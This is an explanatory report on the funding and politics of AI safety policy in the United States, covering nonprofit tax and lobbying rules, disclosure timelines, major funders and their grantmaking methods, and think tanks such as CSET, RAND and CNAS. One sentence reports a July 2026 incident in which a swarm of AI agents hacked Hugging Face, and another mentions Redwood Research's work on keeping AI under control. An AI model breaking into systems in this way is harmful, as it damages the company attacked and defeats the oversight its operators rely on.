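# Funders, think tanks and advocacy groups in AI safety politics: who does what, and who has influence

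## The organisations and the rules that separate their roles

AI safety politics is the effort to shape public policy on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, together with the opposition to that effort. The risks include AI systems that help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and systems that act outside their developers' control. Most proposed measures would require the companies that build the most capable models to do things such as test them before release or report serious accidents. In the United States, people also disagree about whether states may write such rules themselves or whether Congress should pass a preemption law, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

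Besides the organisations that raise these risks, companies and investors lobby on AI policy, and they disagree among themselves. According to *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article in the AI policy news site Transformer, the group Build American AI advocates the federal frameworks that OpenAI and the venture capital firm a16z prefer, while OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has given money to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Civil-rights groups, privacy campaigners and labour unions also try to influence AI policy, because they are concerned about harm that AI already does or may do soon, such as hiring tools that mark down women, police use of face recognition, and job losses. They often want some of what the safety groups want, such as disclosure by developers, but some think that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from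 people whom AI is hurting now.

### The kinds of organisation

The political limits on an American nonprofit depend on the section of the tax code that exempts it. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains these limits for members of Congress. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in exchange it may lobby only within limits and may not back candidates. Think tanks, which produce policy research and advice, usually take this form. A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) funded by few sources, often a single family, and it faces tighter rules than "public charities", which have many funders. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and do some election work, but its donors generally get no deduction. Trade associations and unions are exempt under other sections and have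 much the same political freedom as a 501(c)(4).

Super PACs appeared in 2010, after two court rulings allowed unlimited spending that is independent of candidates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, these committees may raise and spend any amount for or against federal candidates, provided that they give candidates no money and do not coordinate with them.

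The terms "donor adviser" and "fellowship programme" describe what an organisation does, not its legal form. A donor adviser recommends where a rich person or a foundation should give money, and a fellowship programme pays an outside expert to work temporarily in a government office. Either can be part of a charity, in which case it must follow the rules that apply to that charity.

| Kind of organisation | What it may do | What it must disclose, and to whom | How late |
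|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Make grants and pay for research. It owes tax on any lobbying and may not back candidates. | A public tax return that names its donors and its grants | Yearly; nearly two years for some gifts |
| Donor adviser | Recommend grants, within the limits of its own legal form | Nothing as an adviser; the body that pays reports the grant | On the payer's timetable |
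| 501(c)(3) think tank or charity | Research without limit and some lobbying. It may not back candidates. | A public tax return with lobbying totals but no donors' names; reports to Congress if its lobbying passes the thresholds | Yearly for the return; 20 days after the quarter for lobbying |
| 501(c)(4) | Lobby without limit; do election work that is not its primary activity | A public tax return without donors' names; lobbying reports to Congress; reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) if it buys election advertising itself | As above; one or two days for large election spending |
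| Super PAC | Raise and spend without limit on elections, independently of candidates | Donors and spending, to the FEC, which publishes them | Monthly or quarterly in 2026; one or two days for large election spending |
| Fellowship programme | Pay experts who work in government, usually as part of a charity | The charity's tax return | Yearly |

Lobbying reports come out much faster than Form 990, the tax return. An organisation whose year ends in December files its Form 990 by the following May and can extend that to November, so the public may not learn of a January 2026 grant until November 2027. For lobbying reports on the last quarter of 2025, the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* gave a deadline of January 20, 2026.

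### What counts as lobbying

Tax law and lobbying disclosure law define lobbying differently, which matters a good deal for think tanks. Tax law defines it as an attempt to influence legislation by contacting legislators or urging the public to contact them. Chung lists activities that may not count: nonpartisan analysis and research, discussion of broad issues that doesn't address specific bills, testimony at a legislature's request, and contact with executive agencies on matters other than legislation. So a think tank can publish a study of how to test AI models, brief the Commerce Department on it, accept a committee's invitation to testify, and still have spent nothing on lobbying for tax purposes.

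The disclosure law can cover lobbying contacts with White House staff and political appointees as well as with Congress, according to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). But an employee counts as a lobbyist only if she makes more than one such contact and spends at least 20% of her working time for that employer or client on lobbying and preparing for it over three months. An organisation with its own lobbyists need not register until its lobbying costs pass $16,000 in a quarter. An analyst could therefore spend nine working days a quarter on meetings about a bill without her employer having to register on her account.

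Charities also face a limit on how much lobbying they do. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. That phrase has no fixed threshold, but Chung cites cases in which courts accepted lobbying at between 5% and 20% of spending. Most public charities can instead choose a sliding scale, which lets them spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual spending, 15% of the second, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. On that scale, a think tank with a budget of $4 million may spend $350,000 on lobbying without being taxed on it, of which no more than $87,500 may go on appeals to the public. A charity reaches the $1 million ceiling at a budget of $17 million. Fewer than 2% of eligible charities used the sliding scale, according to a 2012 article that Chung cites.

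### Why the work splits

Private foundations have no such allowance. A foundation generally pays a 20% tax on whatever it spends on lobbying, and a further 100% if it does not correct the expenditure in time. The tax also applies to grants that a foundation earmarks for lobbying, so it cannot avoid the tax by paying a charity to lobby on its behalf.

A foundation can, however, give money without an earmark. *General support grants to public charities*, from the IRS, the federal tax agency, describes a charity that tells a foundation it does a little lobbying on mental health law. The foundation's general grant stays free of the tax even if the charity later spends the money on that lobbying. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a foundation funding a particular project can give no more than the part of the budget that does not go to lobbying. If a think tank plans a $500,000 project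 on AI incident reporting and sets aside $50,000 of it for lobbying, the foundation can pay up to $450,000, and the rest must come from another source.

Grants to a 501(c)(4) are harder for a foundation to make. The law firm Adler & Colvin's *Lobbying overview for private foundations* notes that a foundation that funds anything other than a public charity must supervise the money and expressly forbid lobbying with it. A foundation can still pay a 501(c)(4) to do research, but groups take that status in order to lobby. A movement that depends on foundation grants is therefore likely to have many researchers and few lobbyists, even if its donors would have preferred a different mix.

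The usual remedy is to set up more than one organisation, an approach the Supreme Court pointed to in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). A group that wanted charitable status and planned to lobby heavily argued that the limit on lobbying violated its freedom of speech. The Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress had only declined to subsidise the group's lobbying. The group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) and keep a separate 501(c)(3) for its other work. Advocacy organisations in many fields now come in such pairs, often with the same founders or some of the same staff. The paired organisations can share aims but must keep separate accounts.

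The IRS lets a 501(c)(4) make lobbying its primary activity, but not election work. What counts as "primary" is unclear, within limits, because the IRS considers staff time, volunteers and purposes as well as money. Chung recounts that the IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013, received a record number of public comments and never finished them, and that Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. People who mainly want to win elections therefore have good reason to use a super PAC.

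### Two dollars and where their trails end

Suppose a donor gives a dollar to a private foundation, which passes it to a think tank as general support. The foundation's public tax return lists the grant and names the donor if her gifts were large enough (generally $5,000 in the year). The think tank's return shows its total spending on lobbying, but neither return shows whether the donor's dollar paid for a paper on model testing, the rent, or an hour in a senator's office. Because the think tank pools its money, there may be no answer to which of these the dollar funded. If the donor gives directly to the think tank instead, the IRS receives her name but removes it from the public copy of the return.

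Money can also go to a 501(c)(4), which gives it to a super PAC, which buys an advertisement against a candidate. The public can see the later steps of this route but not the original donor. The FEC's *Supplemental filing information for PACs and parties (2026)* requires super PACs to report monthly or quarterly this year, with extra reports within 24 or 48 hours for some advertising. The super PAC must name the 501(c)(4) as its donor, and the 501(c)(4) must list the payment on its own tax return. But the 501(c)(4) tells the IRS only the size of each large gift, not who gave it, so the IRS has no name to disclose. Transformer described this route at Public First Action and added that the arrangement is not uncommon in Washington.

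The donor might have had less anonymity if the 501(c)(4) had bought the advertisement itself. In *Citizens for Responsibility & Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (2020), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck down an FEC rule that required such groups to name only donors who had paid for a specific advertisement. The court read the statute as requiring them to disclose contributors who give more than $200, whether or not the money was linked to the advertisement.

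It is doubtful that anyone would enforce this at present, because the FEC needs four of its six commissioners to act and has two. CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported in October that FEC staff still collect and publish filings, but that the commission has been unable to open investigations or issue fines since May 2025, and that its backlog rose in a year from 154 cases to 307. In December, Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), relaying the New York Times, put the period without a quorum at 19 months, the longest in half a century. The filings remain the best available record of election money, but for now they depend largely on filers complying voluntarily.

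### Planned and emergent division of labour

An outsider may suspect a planned division of labour when the same donors fund a think tank, a lobbying group and a fellowship programme that all favour similar laws, and sometimes there is one. The division is planned when the same people decide which body will do the research, which will lobby and which will run advertisements, as when one set of founders creates a 501(c)(3), a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC together.

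The same pattern can also emerge without anyone directing it. A foundation funds research because the tax rules make research easy to fund. Economists and engineers go to think tanks, and former congressional aides go to lobbying groups. Each organisation learns what the others already do and gradually takes on work they don't do. People who know one another and share a worry will end up in complementary jobs, and a chart of their grants and friendships would look much the same as if someone had planned it.

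A shared donor is therefore weak evidence of direction. Better evidence would be an agreement on who does what, or one person who sets priorities for several bodies. Under the lobbying rules, the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House apply a similar test, distinguishing an organisation that "actively participates" in another's lobbying, for instance by choosing its lobbyists or ranking its legislative priorities, from one that only donates or receives reports. A registered lobbying group must name an outside organisation that pays more than $5,000 towards its lobbying in a quarter and also takes an active part in directing it. It does not have to name a funder that only pays. The absence of a funder's name is therefore consistent with a division of labour that emerged without planning, but also with a planned one if the planning was informal or concerned research rather than lobbying.

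### Funding, access, agreement and influence

Disputes about these organisations often shift between four kinds of claim. The first is about funding, which means that one party's money pays for another's work, as when a foundation covers half the salaries at a think tank. This shows that the think tank depends on the foundation to some degree, but not that the foundation chose its conclusions. The second is about access, which means the chance to put a case to someone with power. A think tank director who gets an hour with a senator's staff has access, even if the staff soon forget the conversation.

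Agreement means that an official's actions match what an organisation wants. For example, a think tank might recommend that AI companies report serious accidents, and a senator might introduce a bill that requires them to. She may have promised voters the same thing before the think tank was founded.

An organisation has influenced an official only if she did something that she would not have done, or would have done differently, without it. If a senator's draft bill gave companies thirty days to report an AI accident, and her staff cut that to three because of a think tank's memo, the think tank influenced the text. If she had never thought of AI accidents as a matter for Congress until the think tank briefed her, it had agenda influence, which is a change in which problems officials treat as worth acting on. Both claims depend on what she would have done otherwise, which tax returns, lobbying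 reports and election filings do not record.

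## How funders decide what gets done

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, provides more than half of the AI safety funding counted in Manifund's regularly updated *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). About a dozen other funders provide the rest, and they choose their grants in quite different ways. Their choices affect policy because think tanks need funding to do work such as briefing senators.

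### Staff who go looking for projects

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In Stanford PACS's interview *Philanthropy inflection point*, Tuna said the couple worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to build a separate organisation whose research any donor with similar aims could use, rather than hiring their own grantmaking staff.

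Luke Muehlhauser leads its work on AI governance. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he explained that some grants begin as proposals, which staff often reshape. Others renew support for past grantees, especially those that could grow quickly. For the rest, staff decide that the field lacks something, recruit a founder to supply it and help the new organisation get started. For example, Muehlhauser wanted someone to publish a credible scorecard of AI companies, and someone to promote technology for verifying international agreements. Many of the gaps weren't attracting good applications, so he had moved staff towards this kind of work and closed a call for proposals to make room for it.

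Few people need to agree to a grant at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. According to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney in 2026 to take over American AI policy from Muehlhauser, and hopes he will eventually handle all of it. A Washington policy group that wants Coefficient Giving's money would then have to persuade one small team.

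Two European funders also rely on their own staff. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, finds most of its grants through its own research and does not answer most proposals. Astralis, which has British and Swedish arms, pools money from more than a dozen donors and spends it mainly on AI safety in Europe and Asia. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

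The Future of Life Institute makes grants but also campaigns on AI in its own name. Manifund reports that the institute's 2025 list has eight grants worth $7.1 million, of which $2.3 million went to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. The institute accepts unsolicited requests only through one open programme, which pays people to make online content about AI safety. In September 2026 it steered applicants to that programme towards certain themes, including the AI industry's "race-to-replace" and the loss of human control, by telling them it would favour those themes.

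### Advice to donors

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises donors. It designs giving plans for donors who give at least $1 million a year, and it runs private funds for those who can put in $100,000. Donors with a personal plan can reject Longview's recommendations, while donors to the private funds leave the choice to its staff.

A Longview employee put the funder's AI giving for 2025 at more than $60 million. Outsiders can learn little about where that money went. The only figure Longview has published about its Frontier AI Fund is that the fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months.

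### The S-process

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for most of the grants of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He lists the policies he favours, which include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, but he leaves much of the choice between applicants to part-time recommenders. The fund combines their opinions through a method it calls the S-process:

1. An organisation applies, and may also ask for a "speculation grant" to expedite its request. About 40 volunteers and advisers, known as speculators, can each approve such grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. A speculation grant guarantees the application a place in the next round.
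2. Recommenders read the applications. The 2026 round had twelve of them, two of whom were anonymous.
3. For each application, a recommender specifies a marginal utility function, a curve that shows how much good she expects from each further dollar. The curve normally falls as the grant grows.
4. The recommenders discuss the applications and change their curves as they go.
5. Each funder specifies similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
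6. Software uses all these curves to simulate what would happen if the funders delegated their money to the recommenders.
7. The funders adjust the results and settle the final amounts.

*The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, an announcement of an earlier round, describes the curves and the simulation. Suppose a recommender thinks the best use of money is to give a certain think tank its first $200,000, and would then rather fund a fellowship. If the simulation gives her $300,000, it sends $200,000 to the think tank and $100,000 to the fellowship, even if no other recommender favors the think tank. The same application might fail in a committee that needed a majority, so groups that divide opinion should do better under the S-process.

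The funders keep a good deal of control because they decide how much to trust each recommender and make the final adjustments. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder. The fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round application announcement* estimated that $2 million to $4 million would go through a special "Freedom" track and $10 million to $20 million through the main one. Manifund reports that the Freedom track ended with $31.2 million and the main track with $13.5 million. Recommendations for the whole round totaled $63.1 million, more than twice the top of the fund's estimate.

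The company that runs the process can also stop a grant. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged in September 2026 that some applications recommended by evaluators went no further, and that some evaluators objected. The company does not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It set up a panel of nine outside organisations that can comment on disputed grants but not veto them. It has named four of the nine, including the research group FAR.AI, which lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

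Lightcone Commons, which launched in July 2026, runs a similar process with less paperwork. It expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, on the advice of fifteen part-time evaluators.

### Individuals with a budget

Under regranting, a funder gives a person a sum of money and lets that person choose which projects to fund. Manifund runs a regranting programme and counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 each on average. A regrantor can support a project based on what she knows about the people involved, without convincing anyone else.

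In *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, Manifund supports its case for regranting with the example of Timaeus, a technical research group that got its first $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new organisation for which Coefficient Giving approved $160 million. Manifund chose a success, so the example is weak evidence of how the typical grant turns out, but it does show that a group can start with small funders and reach the largest one later.

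Several other funders specialise in small or quick grants. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.2 million by November 2026. Coefficient Giving has given BlueDot $25.6 million and transferred one of its own grant programmes to it. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools donors' money and is run by one full-time person, its founder, JueYan Zhang. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Its departing managers blamed the closure partly on friction with their host institution over some kinds of grant, including those close to policy.

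### How concentrated the money is

The table gives Manifund's figures from November 2026, with the smallest funders combined in one row. The figures cover all of AI safety, including a great deal of technical research.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($M) | Expected in 2026 ($M) | Who chooses the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Its staff |
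| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Donors, on its advice; its staff for private funds |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Its staff |
| Astralis | No figure | 100 | Its staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommenders and funders |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Evaluators and funders |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Its founder |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Staff, outside reviewers or regrantors |
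| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

In the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Its shares were almost the same in the July edition, which listed totals of $554 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026. But the bulletin's forecasts have been shaky. The July edition estimated Longview's giving by doubling the half-year rise in a figure on Longview's website, which implies about $350 million for 2026. By November the estimate was $200 million, based on hiring material that Longview has since taken down.

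Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 funding for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" at $351 million. It is unclear whether that includes policy grants. Coefficient's share of the total listed for 2025 falls to 69% if it does, and rises to 76% if the figure leaves out the governance team's $140 million.

The $1 billion forecast for 2026 comes from Muehlhauser, who expected roughly that much in AI grants from Good Ventures alone. In September, Coefficient Giving said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI, and reported $352 million in commitments in August. An earlier Coefficient job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, put the total for AI and biosecurity together at about $1 billion. If the advertisement was right, and biosecurity gets no more than the $150 million it had received by September, Coefficient's share of the 2026 total would be 50%.

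Its published grants are too incomplete to settle the matter. By mid-October, the two grant lists that Manifund uses included only $287 million for 2026 and omitted the $160 million for Resolution.

The totals count some money twice, as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes grants. The table also leaves out the Future of Life Institute and the Packard Foundation. Packard, a large general funder, gave $450,000 over two years for meetings between leading scientists on AI risk, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Donations made directly to a 501(c)(4) may leave no public record (see the previous section).

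Moskovitz provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If all of Coefficient's $1 billion comes from Good Ventures, he and Tuna provide about 56% of the expected money. But other people helped choose where the $34 million outside Coefficient went, so it adds more to the couple's share of the money than to their control over it.

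### How much of it goes to policy

Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team directed more than $140 million in 2025. That is about 34% of the $409 million in the table, or 29% if the true total was $491 million. But the team defines its field broadly, and besides policy research and advocacy it funds tests of AI models and ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement.

The public grant lists offer a rough check. Manifund labels the grants in its database by cause, but warns that AI did most of the labelling and may have made mistakes. The next table groups 49 AI grants, sorted by hand according to the grant's title and the recipient's main work. They come from Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* and Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, date from roughly the first half of 2025, and total $94 million. Each grant counts once, even if it appears on more than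 one list.

| Class | What it includes | Largest grant | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Governance research, advocacy, policy fellowships | Center for a New American Security, $8.3M | 14 | $28.8M | 31% |
| Policy or technical | Research on AI trends; tools for outside audits | OpenMined, $10.9M | 4 | $19.3M | 21% |
| Training and recruitment | Courses and fellowships with no policy focus | BlueDot Impact, $25.6M | 11 | $29.2M | 31% |
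| Technical research | Safety methods, benchmarks, computing costs | UC Berkeley, $3.4M | 20 | $16.7M | 18% |

On this count, policy gets 31% of the money, or 51% if all four doubtful grants count as policy. The sample is far from random, and one grant can shift the share. The lists leave out $11.5 million for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, which appears in Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Adding it would raise the lower figure to 38%. About a third seems a fair estimate for 2025, though the share could be much higher.

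Policy money is probably about as concentrated as AI safety money in general. The other funders in the first table gave $157 million in 2025, not all of it for policy. Coefficient's $140 million would be 47% of the combined sum if they had spent everything on policy, and 73% if they had spent a third. Both figures ignore funders outside the table.

### Steering without giving orders

When a funder creates an organisation, it makes the most important decision, what the organisation will work on, before anyone is hired. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving started Project Tailwind, a search for founders, with a list of projects it wants started and funding that can range from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Anyone who applies to start a project on that list already agrees with Coefficient about what needs doing, so Coefficient won't have to direct them towards it later. Founders may still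 take a project in an unexpected direction, and Coefficient says it wants to hear their own ideas.

A new organisation can end up doing important work well outside its original plan. Coefficient Giving helped start Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and still funds it. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called in Redwood as one of two key outside groups, as Smith reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026).

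Once an organisation has been founded, the terms of its grants matter most. General support lets it change what it works on. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received $11.5 million in general support for two years, so its staff could switch subjects without asking. A restricted grant pays for a particular task. The Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, received $240,597 for an "AI Chip Export Control Initiative" and probably could not have spent it on a different subject, such as liability law. The tax rules on lobbying give a charity another reason to prefer general support.

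A grant's length affects how often the grantee has to satisfy its funder. In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, $68 million over three years. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, received at least six grants worth a total of $8.2 million between November 2024 and June 2025. Five were for general support. Four of the six appear in Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, and Good Ventures lists the two from May and June. Frequent grants give a funder more chances to object, but they may also just mean that the grantee was growing and kept asking for more. The lists don't show whether that was true of GovAI.

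A funder can decline to renew a grant without giving a reason. When Open Philanthropy stopped supporting the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, it made an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations. The center survived, and in 2026 it was a named member of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisory panel. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group with a similar name, closed in 2025 when it ran short of money.

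A funder's refusal is hard to interpret. In the comments on Muehlhauser's post, a former recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why they still lacked money if Coefficient had so much to give. Muehlhauser would not discuss particular groups, but said that a good organisation may want other funders, may offer less benefit per dollar than Coefficient requires, may have found new uses for money since its last review, or may be waiting for a review that nobody has time to do. None of these reasons concerns the group's opinions, but a director who hears only "no" may suspect that those opinions were the problem and make the next proposal more cautious.

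### Whether concentration narrows debate

People who worry about concentration may mean that grantees adjust their conclusions to please the funder they depend on. They may also mean that the funder's preferences determine which groups exist, so some views have no well-paid advocate even if every grantee says exactly what it thinks. General support and long grants make grantees less dependent, but they don't change how the funder chooses whom to support. That choice matters more with the shift towards headhunting founders, since the funder now often picks both the problem and the person to work on it.

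Coefficient Giving has some good answers to suspicions about how it chooses what to fund. It has long asked other donors to contribute, and its November newsletter (Open Philanthropy, 2025) promoted an essay on why AI safety needs more philanthropic money. The newsletter also promoted two essays on why Coefficient funds work to gain AI's benefits as well as reduce its risks. Muehlhauser considers a grantee's wish to find other funders a reason not to fund its whole budget. Coefficient has also said that by default it will give away its stakes in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. That rule doesn't address the suspicion that its opinions are narrow, but it makes self-interest a poor explanation for its choices.

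The other funders seem to reach different people. Muehlhauser was unfamiliar with many of the grantees on a recent Survival and Flourishing Fund list, though Coefficient had also funded many of the others. A grantee can also have several funders. FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from five principal backers, including Coefficient.

But these funders are not entirely separate. Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. If those donors follow its advice, Coefficient will provide a smaller share of the money but decide where more of the grants go. A table of dollars given by each funder would then make the field look more diverse than it was.

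Better evidence would show whether think tanks adopt Coefficient's views because they depend on its money or whether it selects groups that already agree with it. To test for dependence, a researcher could compare what think tanks recommended before and after they gained or lost Coefficient's money, on questions that divide the field, such as whether Congress should override state AI laws. If grantees moved towards the funder's known position and similar groups without its money did not, that would suggest pressure. Groups that received exit grants would be especially useful to study, because they no longer had to worry about getting their funding renewed.

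Testing whether funders narrow the debate through selection requires records of rejected applications, which only the funders hold. If Coefficient turned down competent groups with unpopular policy views more often than equally competent groups with familiar ones, it would narrow the range of funded views even if no grantee changed what it wrote. A weaker test is possible with public data, because in 2026 Moskovitz's money went out both through Coefficient's staff and through the S-process. Someone could compare the policy groups funded by each route, checking how many of the S-process choices had never had a grant from Coefficient and what those groups wanted from government.

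## How think tanks turn grants into policy proposals

A grant mostly pays for people's time, which a think tank has to turn into something officials can use. The usual steps are to choose research questions, hire people, publish a report, brief officials privately, testify in public and supply draft text for a bill or an order. Researchers often skip or rearrange these steps, and many projects never produce draft text. The fullest public records cover three think tanks in Washington: Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

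### The grants

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to launch CSET. It explained why in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Staff expected governments to face growing calls to act on AI, and wanted officials to have good advisers because they thought the results would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. They also thought national security officials cared too much about staying ahead of other countries, since a technological lead does nothing to prevent accidents or an arms race.

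The grant was largely a bet on CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million over three years. An article on CSET's website put this grant at $42 million, which press reports usually repeat. Good Ventures also lists an $8 million grant from January 2021, which brings the total to about $102 million. The $97 million in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) seems to leave out the January grant.

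Matheny became RAND's chief executive in 2022. RAND is far older and larger than CSET and does much of its work for government agencies. In 2023, Open Philanthropy began making gifts to RAND, most of which Matheny could spend at his discretion.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5M | A technology policy training programme and a research fund |
| May 2023 | $14M | Biosecurity |
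| October 2023 | $10.5M | Training, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund |
| 2024 | $13.5M in three gifts | Emerging technology programmes and RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5M | The same four purposes as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10M over three years | Canary, a project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

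These gifts total $56 million. The 2023 and 2024 amounts come from Open Philanthropy's records, including *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. The 2025 amounts come from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* and Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which reproduces the funder's description. Politico reported the biosecurity gift as $10 million, but Open Philanthropy lists $14 million for what appears to be the same gift.

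CNAS has received less. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.1 million over three years for work on AI policy, and $116,744 for projects by CNAS researcher Paul Scharre. The $8.3 million grant of 2025 (see the previous section) was larger than both combined. CNAS took in $14.1 million in 2024, according to InfluenceWatch's critical profile *Center for a New American Security*, so one year's share of the three-year grant would be about 12% of its income. CSET, by contrast, got almost all of its early money from Open Philanthropy.

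Newer institutes such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and GovAI get smaller sums but may depend on them more, because they work only on AI. If donors lost interest in AI, RAND could move its analysts to defence or health, which these institutes don't cover.

### Questions, people and reports

A government agency that commissions a study sets its question, but donor funding lets a think tank study questions that no agency has paid for. RAND describes much of the research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology as independently initiated and supported by donors. The centre aims to shape policy as well as provide evidence, according to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026).

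At this first step, researchers risk choosing questions that nobody can answer yet. In 2019, Open Philanthropy worried that people understood advanced AI too poorly for CSET to give useful advice, and that CSET might bring on harmful regulation too early by drawing officials' attention to AI. A funder can also narrow the questions before anyone applies. Open Philanthropy's earlier call for AI governance projects was open to anyone, but it listed six subject areas. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, due in January 2026, was for projects that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Researchers with other concerns had to reshape their ideas or look for funding elsewhere.

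CSET hired people whom officials already had reason to trust. Its founding team included William Hannas, formerly the CIA's leading analyst of Chinese science, and Jamie Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court. Helen Toner, also on the founding team, came from Open Philanthropy. Some people at RAND and CSET are fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through the Horizon Institute, which the next section covers.

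Hiring from a small circle can leave a think tank with shared blind spots. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* found that all five people who wrote a RAND report on AI security had strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI catastrophe as one of its main concerns. One of the five, Sella Nevo, replied that the movement was until recently one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably come across it. That is a reasonable explanation of the overlap, but it does not make the group more varied. RAND also employs sceptics, such as Marek Posard, a military sociologist who called the philosophical quarrel over AI a distraction and told VentureBeat that "very real problems" exist today (*AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI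 security*).

Policy reports on advanced AI often have to rely on judgement, because few of the laws they discuss have ever been tried. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts which measures would best prevent a catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which participants typically answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. This gives legislators' aides a comparison of options that they could not easily make themselves, but its quality depends on the choice of a small number of experts.

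Reports based on exercises have a related weakness. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises about how the American government should respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work. Participants' recommendations depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that bypassed normal government procedures. An official who reads only the recommendations could easily miss how much they depend on that belief.

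Reports can also come out months after the events they describe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a roundtable on AI and biological weapons that took place seven months earlier, in June 2025. The federation held the event with the Future of Life Institute and disclosed the partnership at the front of the report.

### The licensing proposal of April 2023

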